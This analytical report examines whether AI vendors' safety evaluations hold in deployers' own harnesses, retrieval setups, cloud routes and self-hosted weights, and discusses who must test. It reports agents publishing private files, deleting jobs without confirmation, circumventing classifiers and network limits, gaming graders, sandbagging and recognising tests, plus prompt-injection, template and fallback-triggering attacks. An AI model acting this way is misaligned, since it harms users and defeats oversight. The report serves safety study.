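The system prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, tells the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files without logging in. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but concluded that the harness's approval setting and the instruction to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation. It published the files. In another run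 of the same task, Kimi-K3 stopped because it decided that the instruction was about finishing tasks and did not override its judgement on safety.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.8-Max caused the most harm in Claude Code, not Codex. Feng and colleagues also turned off permission checks in Claude Code, and both approvals and the built-in sandbox in Codex, so the rates describe unattended agents, not the products in their stricter modes. But many developers want unattended agents and have an ordinary reason to add instructions to keep going. Anthropic's guide to Opus 5.5 lists stopping partway through a long task among the problems developers may need to fix.

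Safety instructions can also disable the harness. Gringras tried a harness called the Recursive Language Model, in which the model works through its input by writing code and calling itself. With a benchmark's restrictive instructions as the system prompt, GPT-5.2 stopped using the harness's functions in all ten cases. Elsewhere in the experiment, the harness's own prompt replaced the benchmark's instructions in the calls that split up a question or criticised an answer. Deployers should therefore check that their safety prompt reaches every call.

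### Retrieval and memory

Many products search a company's documents and add what they find to the prompt. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) studied how this affects five open-weight models, using 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. They gave each model no documents, a set of documents that included the answer, related articles without the answer, or random harmless articles.

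Safety fell most when the documents contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B correctly answered 15.9% of the harmful questions with no documents, 2.3% with random articles, 17.3% with related articles, and 82.9% with documents containing the answer. All five models behaved most safely with random articles, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the drop in safety. However, a model given irrelevant documents may just be reporting that it cannot find the answer, rather than refusing to give it.

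The ranking of the models also changed. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when given either the answer or related articles. The contents of a deployer's document store are therefore part of the configuration. A store of pharmacology manuals, for example, could give a model dangerous details it would not have produced unaided.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found that access to retrieval lowered refusal rates and increased bias, and that the decline persisted in Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models complied more readily when using browsers and multi-step tools, even though no attacker had tampered with anything.

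The evidence on memory is weaker. *ActBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found that the harness changed how exposed an agent was to attacks involving memory and credentials. But the harnesses also differed in how they assembled the prompt and handled tool calls, so the result does not isolate the effect of memory.

### What each view gains

Evidence suggests that the choice of model usually affects safety more than the choice of harness does. In *ActBench*, changing only the model changed the attack success rate by 84.3%. With the model fixed, attacks succeeded at least 73.7% of the time in every harness, so the harnesses cannot have differed by more than about 26 points. In Feng and colleagues' coding results, the 11 models ranged from 19.8% to 97.7% within Mini-SWE-agent, a wider spread than any single model showed across harnesses. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* found the opposite in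 small firms, so which matters more probably depends on how much the configurations differ.

A harness may also make no measurable difference. *Enmo Safety* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a harness designed to oversee it. The overall unsafe rate was 1.8% both without the harness and with its final version, which fixed three test items and broke two. But with 25 items per benchmark, the test could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

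The evidence gives more support to the view that safety depends on the whole configuration. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes safety as "a property of the model operating through a particular harness", and the coding results fit that description. In Mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8 looked equally safe. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3 caused harm on twice as large a share of tasks as Opus 4.8. A company that compared the models in one harness and deployed them in the other would have misjudged their relative safety. Anthropic's browser attack rates all came from the Cowork harness, so they may not hold in other harnesses either.

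The finding about lost answer options is the most useful one for the conditional view because it suggests an assumption of use that a deployer can check. The deployer can log every call the harness makes and see whether it includes the full question, the relevant facts and the safety instructions. Gringras recommends this kind of audit for agents. When nobody knows why a harness weakens a model's refusals, as with the science agents, no vendor can state the condition. Lee and colleagues advise testing the finished agent and retesting it whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. They also recommend running the bare model on the same requests so the developer can tell whether a weakness came from the model or the harness.

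## Which vendor safeguards still run over an API, a cloud platform or one's own servers

Lee and colleagues advise comparing the finished agent with the bare model, but this is hard to do when the vendor hosts the model, because the vendor's filters may block some of the test requests or pass them to a different model. What happens next depends partly on the access route and the deployer's settings.

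### How the cyber safeguard works

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic describes how its safeguard against hacking handles a request:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and flags anything that seems related to hacking.
2. A classifier reviews the flagged traffic. Its judgement and the probe's verdict together decide whether to block the conversation.
3. A blocked request either ends in a refusal or goes to a fallback model, which answers instead.

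Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges, some altered to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and then on attacks from automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agent tasks. The safeguard also deliberately blocks dual-use work, including some legitimate security research. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 card that it still blocks the same search in compiled programs because that is more often a step towards an attack.

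These classifiers fired consistently in every hacking test Anthropic tried. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, and Anthropic publishes no separate hacking scores for it.

The checks review memory, files, search results and content from connected services as well as the user's own words, according to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. An email assistant could therefore stop working because its owner received a newsletter about malware.

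### What an API customer sees

In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request switches to another model by default, and the user sees a notice. On the API, the switch happens only if the developer has set it up. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a response with status code 200, which normally signals success, a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category, such as cyber or biology. Monitoring that counts only errors will therefore miss these refusals. If the block comes before any output, the reply is empty. If it comes partway through, the developer should discard the partial text.

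The model's own refusals can look similar to a classifier's blocks. An older billing guide from Anthropic says that both carry the same stop reason and that the category identifies which classifier fired. A developer who doesn't log the category may mistake a classifier's block for the model's own refusal, and then expect the model to refuse similar requests on a route without the classifier.

Anthropic blocks requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. This category of block can affect ordinary agent software, for example when a harness asks for a "reasoning" field in each tool call. The category has no recommended fallback, so the developer has to change the prompt.

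For most other categories, the developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three. Letting Anthropic choose is simpler, but its recommendations can change even if the developer's code doesn't. A deployer who has tested a specific fallback model should name it.

Some replies from a fallback model are easy to miss in the logs:

- After one fallback, Anthropic may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns lack the usual marker of a handoff, though the response still names the model.
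- In a streamed reply, the fallback model can continue text that the first model began, so one answer can come from two models.
- The fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool. An agent's subagents can therefore stop at a refusal while the main agent continues.

### Whose safety record applies

When a fallback model writes the reply, that model's safety record applies. Fable currently falls back to Opus 4.8 for requests about hacking, and to Opus 5 for requests about biology or building frontier language models. A Fable customer who enables fallback therefore needs to read about the safety of all three models.

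Anthropic repeated part of its automated behavioural audit with the classifiers and fallback switched on to test their effect on general behaviour. For Fable 5.1, it ran about 720 investigations, in which another model tries to draw out bad behaviour, and found minor regressions on several measures. Opus 5 was also more willing to help with forbidden hacking with fallback than alone, though it still scored better than previously released models. In a passage paddo quotes from the card, Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models answering some requests that the newer model would have refused.

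Anthropic still considers the combined system safer than Opus 5 alone. It argues that at scores this low, the audit mostly measures whether a model is willing to help, and that a weaker model's help is less useful to an attacker. This argument is reasonable for misuse, where the danger grows with the model's skill, but it is weaker for prompt injection, because forwarding a company's email to a stranger takes little skill.

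The Fable 5.1 card has direct evidence on injection because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. In a summary line, paddo says that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. The card supports this only for coding:

| Test of Fable 5.1 without injection probes | Share that fell back | Successful attacks that ran on a fallback model |
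|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 95% | All |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | About 64% | All |
| Browser | 16% | 21 of 29 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of 2 |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 5 |

The body of paddo's post is more careful, although it labels the browser result as computer use.

In the first coding test, 9.26% of attacks succeeded. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time, which accounts for the whole figure (0.95 × 9.77% is about 9.3%). Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded, whereas about 36 would have at Opus 4.8's rate. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 again had no failures in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so a little under 90% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 must have worked.

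These comparisons have a weakness, because the two models did not face the same requests. The classifier determined which requests went to Opus 4.8, and the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been weaker or of a different kind. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate was nearly identical whichever model answered, at 0.06% for Opus 4.8 and 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

A comparison between Anthropic's July and September cards is more convincing. Both report results for the Shade attacker on 40 coding scenarios without injection probes. Sonnet 5, which has no fallback in this test, had an attack success rate of about 0.3% and failed in seven scenarios both times, so the test probably did not change much. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and its failed scenarios from 13 to 27. In September, its blocking classifiers were on, and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 57% of its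 requests. Turning on these classifiers, which are meant to stop hackers, seems to have increased the product's attack success rate nearly fivefold in this test.

Injection probes offset part of the loss, lowering Fable 5.1's attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% with the original attacker and from 56.87% to 12.80% with the stronger one. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until it fixes this, an API customer can leave fallback off, so that the agent stops at a flagged request. That would have prevented every successful coding attack on Fable 5.1, but it would also have stopped the agent on most of the tasks.

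Ordinary work should trigger far fewer blocks than a test full of attacks. At the June launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions involved a fallback. But the classifiers also scan outside content, so an attacker may be able to trigger a fallback. Text about malware on a web page could, in principle, switch an agent to the fallback model, which is easier to hijack.

The September card also corrects an error in earlier ones. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking. In the computer-use test without probes, Opus 5's corrected rate without thinking is 3.57%, not the 0.39% in the July card. Thinking appears to protect Opus 5 considerably in computer use, an effect that was not visible in the July figures.

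### Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

A cloud platform can resell a model with the vendor's classifiers still running. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* shows Fable 5 on Bedrock returning the same kind of refusal as Anthropic's API, with a cyber category and an explanation that cites Anthropic's usage policy. The customer then has to retry on another model. AWS offers a credit towards the cost if the customer retries within five minutes and leaves the system prompt, messages and tools unchanged.

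Anthropic offers automatic fallback on its servers only for its own API and the "Anthropic managed" version of Claude on Google Cloud, not the "Google managed" version. "Claude on Google Cloud" is therefore too vague a description for a deployer's records. On other platforms, including Foundry, developers can use Anthropic's software kit or write the retry themselves.

The classifier can also differ between platforms for a while. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on its own platforms on August 6, 2026, with Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry "to follow". The help article still had that wording after Anthropic revised it to cover Fable 5.2, released in November. The clouds may have received the update by then, but a customer cannot tell from the article. Tom's Hardware reported that the July relaunch of Fable 5 also reached Anthropic's own products first and the three clouds later.

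The cloud platforms have their own filters, which work differently from Anthropic's. Amazon offers Guardrails, which Bedrock customers have to configure and switch on. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure described default filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds of its filters for Gemini. General filters like these mostly target offensive or harmful content, so they are a poor substitute for a classifier built to detect attempts to write an exploit. Deployers also cannot assume that a filter described for one company's models covers another company's models on the same platform.

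Monitoring for abuse depends on who keeps the data. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft could store prompts and replies for up to 30 days and have people review suspicious cases, but approved customers could opt out of both. Amazon described Bedrock's abuse detection as automated, with nobody reading customers' prompts. For Mythos-class models, which include Fable, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June launch.

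Stored data lets a monitor find misuse spread across many innocent-looking requests. Without stored data, only the checks made during each request remain. A hospital might still prefer that the vendor not store its prompts because they contain patients' records. It should then treat any claim in the card that depends on later investigation as unsupported for its product, and keep logs that its own staff can review.

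### Self-hosted weights

The vendor's filters do not run on a deployer's own servers, so OpenAI warns in its 2025 model card for the open-weight gpt-oss models that developers may need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its API and products. It also says that attackers can retrain the released weights to remove refusals, and that OpenAI cannot then add protections or withdraw access. Developers should filter the models' raw reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI did not train that reasoning to meet its content rules.

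In its Llama 4 card, Meta similarly expects developers to add filters and to do safety testing and tuning for their own application before they deploy it.

Self-hosting does have one advantage. Because the deployer holds the weights, it can read the model's activations and could build a probe like the one in Anthropic's first stage. The deployer would have to collect examples, train the probe and measure its error rate.

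Many companies rent an open-weight model from a host instead of running it themselves, but a hosted model may not behave like the published one, even under the same name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected replies to the same prompts from commercial hosts and from Meta's original Llama weights, then tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model. The replies differed detectably for 11 of 31 host-and-model combinations, so those services were evidently not running quite what Meta had published. The study did not measure safety, and a detectable difference can be harmless.

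Compression is one likely reason. To save memory, hosts often store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or delete some of the weights (pruning). *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested compressed models on toxicity, bias, privacy and other measures of trustworthiness. Models stored at 4 bits scored about the same as the originals, but storing them at 3 bits or pruning half of their weights lowered the scores significantly. The tested models are now old, so the 4-bit result is encouraging for newer models but doesn't replace testing them.

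A model's refusals can also depend on its chat template, the fixed set of markers that mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply begin. In *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) obtained harmful replies from eight safety-trained models by altering the template or by writing past the end of the user's turn. These were deliberate attacks, but a host that installs the wrong template could weaken a model's refusals by accident. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own format, harmony, and warns that the models do not work properly without it.

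A self-hosting deployer can at least record the exact weights, numerical precision and template it uses and keep them fixed, since nobody else can change them.

### Safeguards that change after release

Deployers who use a hosted model cannot assume they will see every safeguard that affects its output. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in the system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Unlike Anthropic's other interventions, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user".

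Developers objected strongly. On June 11, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reported that Anthropic had apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic revised the card the same day and noted in its changelog that a previous version had described the initial safeguards. Flagged requests now fall back to Opus 5 instead.

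A hidden limit is worse for a deployer than even frequent refusals. A company testing Fable 5 on machine learning work in those first days could have measured deliberately weakened answers and taken them for the model's best, and its logs would not have shown the difference.

The second change came after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it could not verify its users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier.

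Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block others. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

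Later changes reduced unnecessary refusals. According to paddo, Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless requests, and the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions. Anthropic also says Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. If a coding company had measured its refusal rate in June, that figure would have been too low by July and possibly too high by September. The first change, between June and July, came without a new model name, so checking for new model versions would not have caught it.

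### Trusted access

Some customers use the same weights under looser rules. Vetted organisations, for example, use Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, released in September, only through its Life Sciences Verification Program. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, organisations can apply through either that programme or the Cyber Verification Program. The cyber programme also removes blocks in Opus 5 on work such as bug bounty hunting. Enterprise customers can ask for permission to do penetration testing, in which a company's own testers try to break into its systems.

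Trusted access changes which safety claims a customer can rely on. An approved laboratory can no longer count on the biology classifier to stop a dangerous request from one of its own staff. If it builds a tool on Mythos for a wider group of people, it has to decide who may use the tool and check what they ask. According to an online commenter cited by paddo, the cyber programme lifts the safeguards for a whole organisation rather than for individual users. If that is right, the exemption could reach employees who don't work on security.

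A narrower product can avoid this. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. As paddo points out, those customers get its findings but cannot prompt the model themselves.

The safeguards on Mythos vary, even within the 5.1 card. Mythos 5.1 runs with all safeguards off in the hacking tests. In the audit of fallback behaviour, it runs with every classifier except the cyber ones, and a block ends the conversation instead of switching it to another model. A laboratory with only a biology exemption has neither setup, because its cyber classifiers are on and some of its biology safeguards are off.

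## Whether verdicts on dangerous capabilities and misalignment hold elsewhere

Vendors run some tests with their safeguards off to learn what the weights can do. They also publish verdicts on how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do harm, and on how much risk remains after all their precautions. A system card may put all these verdicts in one chapter, but a change of configuration affects some far more than others.

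### What the model can do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds beyond which a model calls for stronger protections. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1, partly as a precaution, but not CB-2.

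Anthropic based these verdicts largely on automated tests of several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from each test. The results don't depend on a chat prompt or a filter, so they apply to every deployer who uses the same weights. For example, a hotel's booking assistant built on Opus 5 uses a model that scored 0.59 on virology questions where experts averaged 0.221.

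A finding that a model can do something carries over more safely than a finding that it can't, because one success shows that the ability is in the weights, while a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong harness. Anthropic documents a small example in a hacking benchmark that awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. In one version of the test, the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14. Anthropic did not use a harness designed to improve scores, so its figure is not an upper limit, and a user with better tools might get further.

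The CB-2 verdict is one of these weaker, negative findings. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged it less capable, partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours to run a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another because it kept getting stuck in loops checking its own work. A harness that broke those loops might narrow the gap. Anthropic also ran no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants for Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not extend the frontier.

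Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with Opus 5 to conclude that the model cannot replace its researchers. It no longer relies on its automated research tasks for this, because Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of them. The staff's experience is relevant to Anthropic's own question, but another company can't use it to determine how much of its own research the model could take over.

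A deployer should treat the results in the capability chapter as a minimum and expect the model to achieve more with specialist tools. This matters most for companies that build scientific or security software, and for those that use the model without the vendor's classifiers. The second group has the full capability without the protections the vendor thought it required.

### How the model tends to behave

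An alignment assessment looks for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving users, getting around restrictions or undermining human oversight. These tendencies depend on context much more than capabilities do. Anthropic says its assessment of Opus 5 focused largely on the model itself, "using a variety of scaffolds and system prompts", rather than on particular products such as Claude Code.

The largest part of the assessment was the full version of Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, with about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 scenarios. The model that ran each session could write the system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results. In some sessions, Opus 5 had real tools on isolated computers. A separate model scored each session on several dozen measures.

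This variety helps the results carry over, because an average over so many different prompts cannot depend heavily on one of them, as the claude.ai child safety score does. If a tendency stays rare across all the prompts, it will probably be rare under another ordinary prompt too, provided the deployer's product resembles the scenarios.

The audit's judge scored every session on every measure, including measures that hardly applied, so Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. A deployer can reasonably conclude from them that Opus 5 behaves better than Opus 4.8 in most respects, but can't tell how often it will misbehave in a particular product.

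The assessment also gave little attention to products in which Opus 5 directs other agents. Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal records. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves in this role, although internal reports suggested that it could pass on other agents' claims without checking them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to cover such settings in future. Until then, a company whose product depends on subagents has little evidence to go on.

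Individual transcripts can be more useful to a deployer than the averages. In one, despite a reminder that any deletion needed the user's confirmation in the current turn, Opus 5 treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. A deployer that wants approval before deletions is therefore safer enforcing it in the permissions, where the model cannot reinterpret it.

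An unusual situation can also bring out behaviour that a broad average would miss. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a hacking test that a configuration error made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt did no damage. Models in ordinary products also face impossible tasks by accident, for example when a password expires or a tool breaks, and a cheating rate measured on solvable tasks would not cover those cases.

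### A rate from Anthropic's own offices

The Opus 5 card also includes evidence from real work. Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, which included some test transcripts, and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and attempts were independent, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one attempt (1 − 0.9999^200). At the same rate, a company whose agents produced a million completions a month would have about 100 that contained an attempt.

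The attempts that Anthropic describes mostly began with an obstacle. After a classifier wrongly blocked a code change, an intermediate snapshot of the model ran the classifier to find out what had triggered it. A near-final version rationalized using a forbidden command, opened a web page with it, and did not tell the user. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases and had no aim of its own. If so, the rate of such attempts depends partly on how often the surrounding software blocks the model. A deployer with strict network rules and an overcautious filter could see more attempts than Anthropic did.

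The rate also counts only what the monitors caught. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's August 2026 description of its internal monitoring. One monitor checked a quarter of the potentially impactful tool calls made through the most common coding harnesses, but Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of some other internal API traffic involving tools. A second stage then removed false alarms, and staff reviewed about 50 cases a week by hand. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the real cases in two categories.

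Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its monitoring now also covers most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. That should make future internal rates more complete, but they will still describe Anthropic's staff, tasks and restrictions. The figure of under 0.01% gives deployers reason to expect such attempts to be rare, but it does not give them a rate of their own to enter in a risk register.

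### What "low risk" takes for granted

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports assess all its models together, and the August 2026 report rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The rating covers only catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic considers eight pathways to them, including a model sabotaging safety research, copying its own weights to outside computers or undermining decisions in a major government. As Mowshowitz notes, the rating excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so an agent could delete a hospital's records without contradicting it.

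For each form of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down into three factors:

*R* = *P* × *H* × *U*

The risk from a misalignment is *P* × *H* × *U*, where *P* is the probability that it occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. *P* depends mostly on the model but also on context, *H* depends on what the model can access, and *U* depends on safeguards and monitoring, much of which the vendor runs. If the vendor's monitoring prevented 90% of the harm, *U* would be 0.1. For a deployer with no comparable monitoring, *U* would be close to 1, so with the same *P* and *H* the risk would be about ten times as high.

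Anthropic's Risk Report argues that catastrophic harm is less likely in customers' use than inside Anthropic, because external use probably involves less of the relevant work and is more conservative. This is plausible for catastrophes, since an email assistant, for example, has no safety research to sabotage. But the argument assumes customers behave this way, and a company that gives unattended agents broad access to its production systems may not. A low total risk across all customers also doesn't show that any one customer's controls are adequate.

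For internal use, Anthropic relies on the argument that a misaligned model would have to make many attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. If a monitor examines a random quarter of attempts and recognises each one it sees, it has about a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten. If it examines only 0.2%, the chance is about 2%. The argument doesn't help a deployer without a monitor. Mowshowitz doubts that it works well even at Anthropic, which failed to notice that one evaluation had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times. Three of those cases involved hacking real websites, and Anthropic found them only in a later review.

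Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February 2026. In April, with Mythos Preview, it kept that rating but said the risk was higher than for previous models. It repeated "very low" in the Opus 5 card on July 24, then raised the rating to "low" in the Risk Report three weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

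The change therefore reflects lower confidence in the argument more than a new measurement of any model. Opus 5's weights were the same in August as in July, but the assessment behind Anthropic's verdict no longer held. A deployer who cites an overall rating should check for a newer Risk Report, because nothing in the product will show that the rating has changed.

Outside experts at METR also questioned a different verdict in the February report, that the risk from AI automating research was very low, in their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR saw some non-public material, while customers have only the redacted public version, but it still concluded that the report did not adequately support the verdict.

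Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" because of its mitigations, which include classifiers, access controls, a rapid response to jailbreaks and security against theft of the weights. A company that self-hosts another vendor's open weights has no such mitigations unless it builds them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that even Anthropic's own biological classifiers did not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this to a flag that marked the traffic as internal. Before relying on a "low" rating that assumes a classifier, a deployer should ask the vendor to confirm that the classifier runs on the deployer's account.

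### When the model suspects a test

All of this evidence is weaker if models can tell when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a test of 1,000 runs found no bad behaviour. Normally, a tester could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. But if the model had voiced suspicion in 960 of the runs, and only the other 40 counted, the limit would rise to about 7%.

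A model that rarely says it suspects a test may still be able to recognise one. In UK AISI's tests of Opus 5, which Anthropic includes in the card, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of unprompted runs. Yet when the testers asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. While Opus 5 was auditing expenses, the tool produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned a grader. The model then reported a total that counted one receipt twice.

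A model may notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic thinks such awareness probably didn't significantly undermine its conclusions about Opus 5, partly because it tested the model in real sandboxes with material from real sessions. It also checked 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and found no sandbagging that would have affected the results. Mowshowitz is more doubtful and argues that awareness would undermine the tests most if the model were dangerously misaligned.

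An experiment in the Risk Report gives that argument some support. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by exploiting loopholes in how its tasks were scored. The retrained model cheated significantly less when the framing of a test revealed that the test was checking for this behaviour. The same framing made no significant difference to the model before that training. This shows that a test can work well on a harmless model and fail on the kind it is meant to catch. Because Anthropic created the problem deliberately, the experiment doesn't establish that released models behave this way.

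A good alignment result is therefore evidence of how the model behaves when it may suspect a test. The model may also suspect deployers' own staged tests, but their logs record real tasks. UK AISI divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A system card mainly reports the audit. A deployer with its own harness and tools has to do most of the monitoring and investigation, which become more important as models get better at recognising audits.

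## Who must test under law and contract

When a deployer's configuration differs from the one the vendor tested, somebody has to test it, and campaigners, vendors and lawmakers disagree about who.

### The case for holding vendors responsible

In February 2024, the US think tank Center for American Progress published *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*. It contrasted the modest safeguards in vendors' own apps with the "almost nonexistent safety requirements" for companies using the same models over an API, and accused vendors of passing responsibility to customers who lacked the means to handle it. It said customers had to piece together safety advice from dozens of documents and could not see how the vendors' safety features worked.

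Six months later, the think tank reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta again and found that none of the companies had made the changes it recommended (*To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*, 2024). It wanted vendors to require every product built on their models to have content filters switched on by default. Microsoft came closest, because its customers had to apply for weaker abuse monitoring and fit one of seven narrow uses.

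The Center for American Progress also wanted users to be able to complain directly to the vendor. People who received a harmful reply from Snapchat's My AI, which used OpenAI's technology, reported it only to Snapchat. A company that breaks the vendor's rules has little reason to pass on such complaints.

Vendors also know things their customers don't, because they have the test sets, train the classifiers and see traffic from many products. A vendor can check once whether a filter runs on a given route, while thousands of customers would each have to infer it from refusals and error codes.

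Some of the think tank's findings are out of date because Anthropic now runs its cyber and biology classifiers on Fable's API traffic. But those classifiers target severe misuse, and for self-harm and child safety, Anthropic still only advises API developers to match the safeguards in its own prompt.

### The case for holding deployers responsible

Vendors can reply that they don't know what each customer is building. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends that developers test their own application before launch, with both typical inputs and attempts to break it. It also recommends that they consider whether the model suits their purpose and have a person review its outputs wherever possible.

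Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, takes a similar view in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Its guidance for vendors covers base models and their interfaces, but says developers still need to evaluate the risks of specific uses. It also says vendors should publish their test methods, results, limitations and any gaps in the testing, and help developers build safely on the model.

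The experiments on harnesses support the vendors' main point, because no vendor can test every harness its customers might write.

Checking every customer's product would also create competition and privacy problems. A vendor would have to inspect products that compete with its own, and a hospital may not want Anthropic reading its patients' conversations. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that companies sometimes avoid monitoring outside developers for privacy or competition reasons, and that Apple's practice of approving every app in advance has raised competition concerns. It also rejects any system that holds only one party liable, including one that puts all the responsibility on vendors.

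Specifying which test is at issue resolves much of this dispute. The vendor is the only party that can confirm that a classifier runs on a particular account, but it can't find out whether a deployer's email assistant will forward correspondence to a stranger. Only the deployer can test that, because the result depends on the deployer's tools and permissions.

Testing the harder cases takes both the vendor and the deployer. For example, Anthropic has the scripted self-harm conversations, and a hospital has the patient chat that should be tested with them. It would be sensible for the vendor to share the test or run it on request, and for the deployer to supply the product. Vendors don't commit to this in their advice to developers.

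### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns different duties to "providers" and "deployers", and it defines "deployer" more narrowly than everyday usage does. Under Article 3, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

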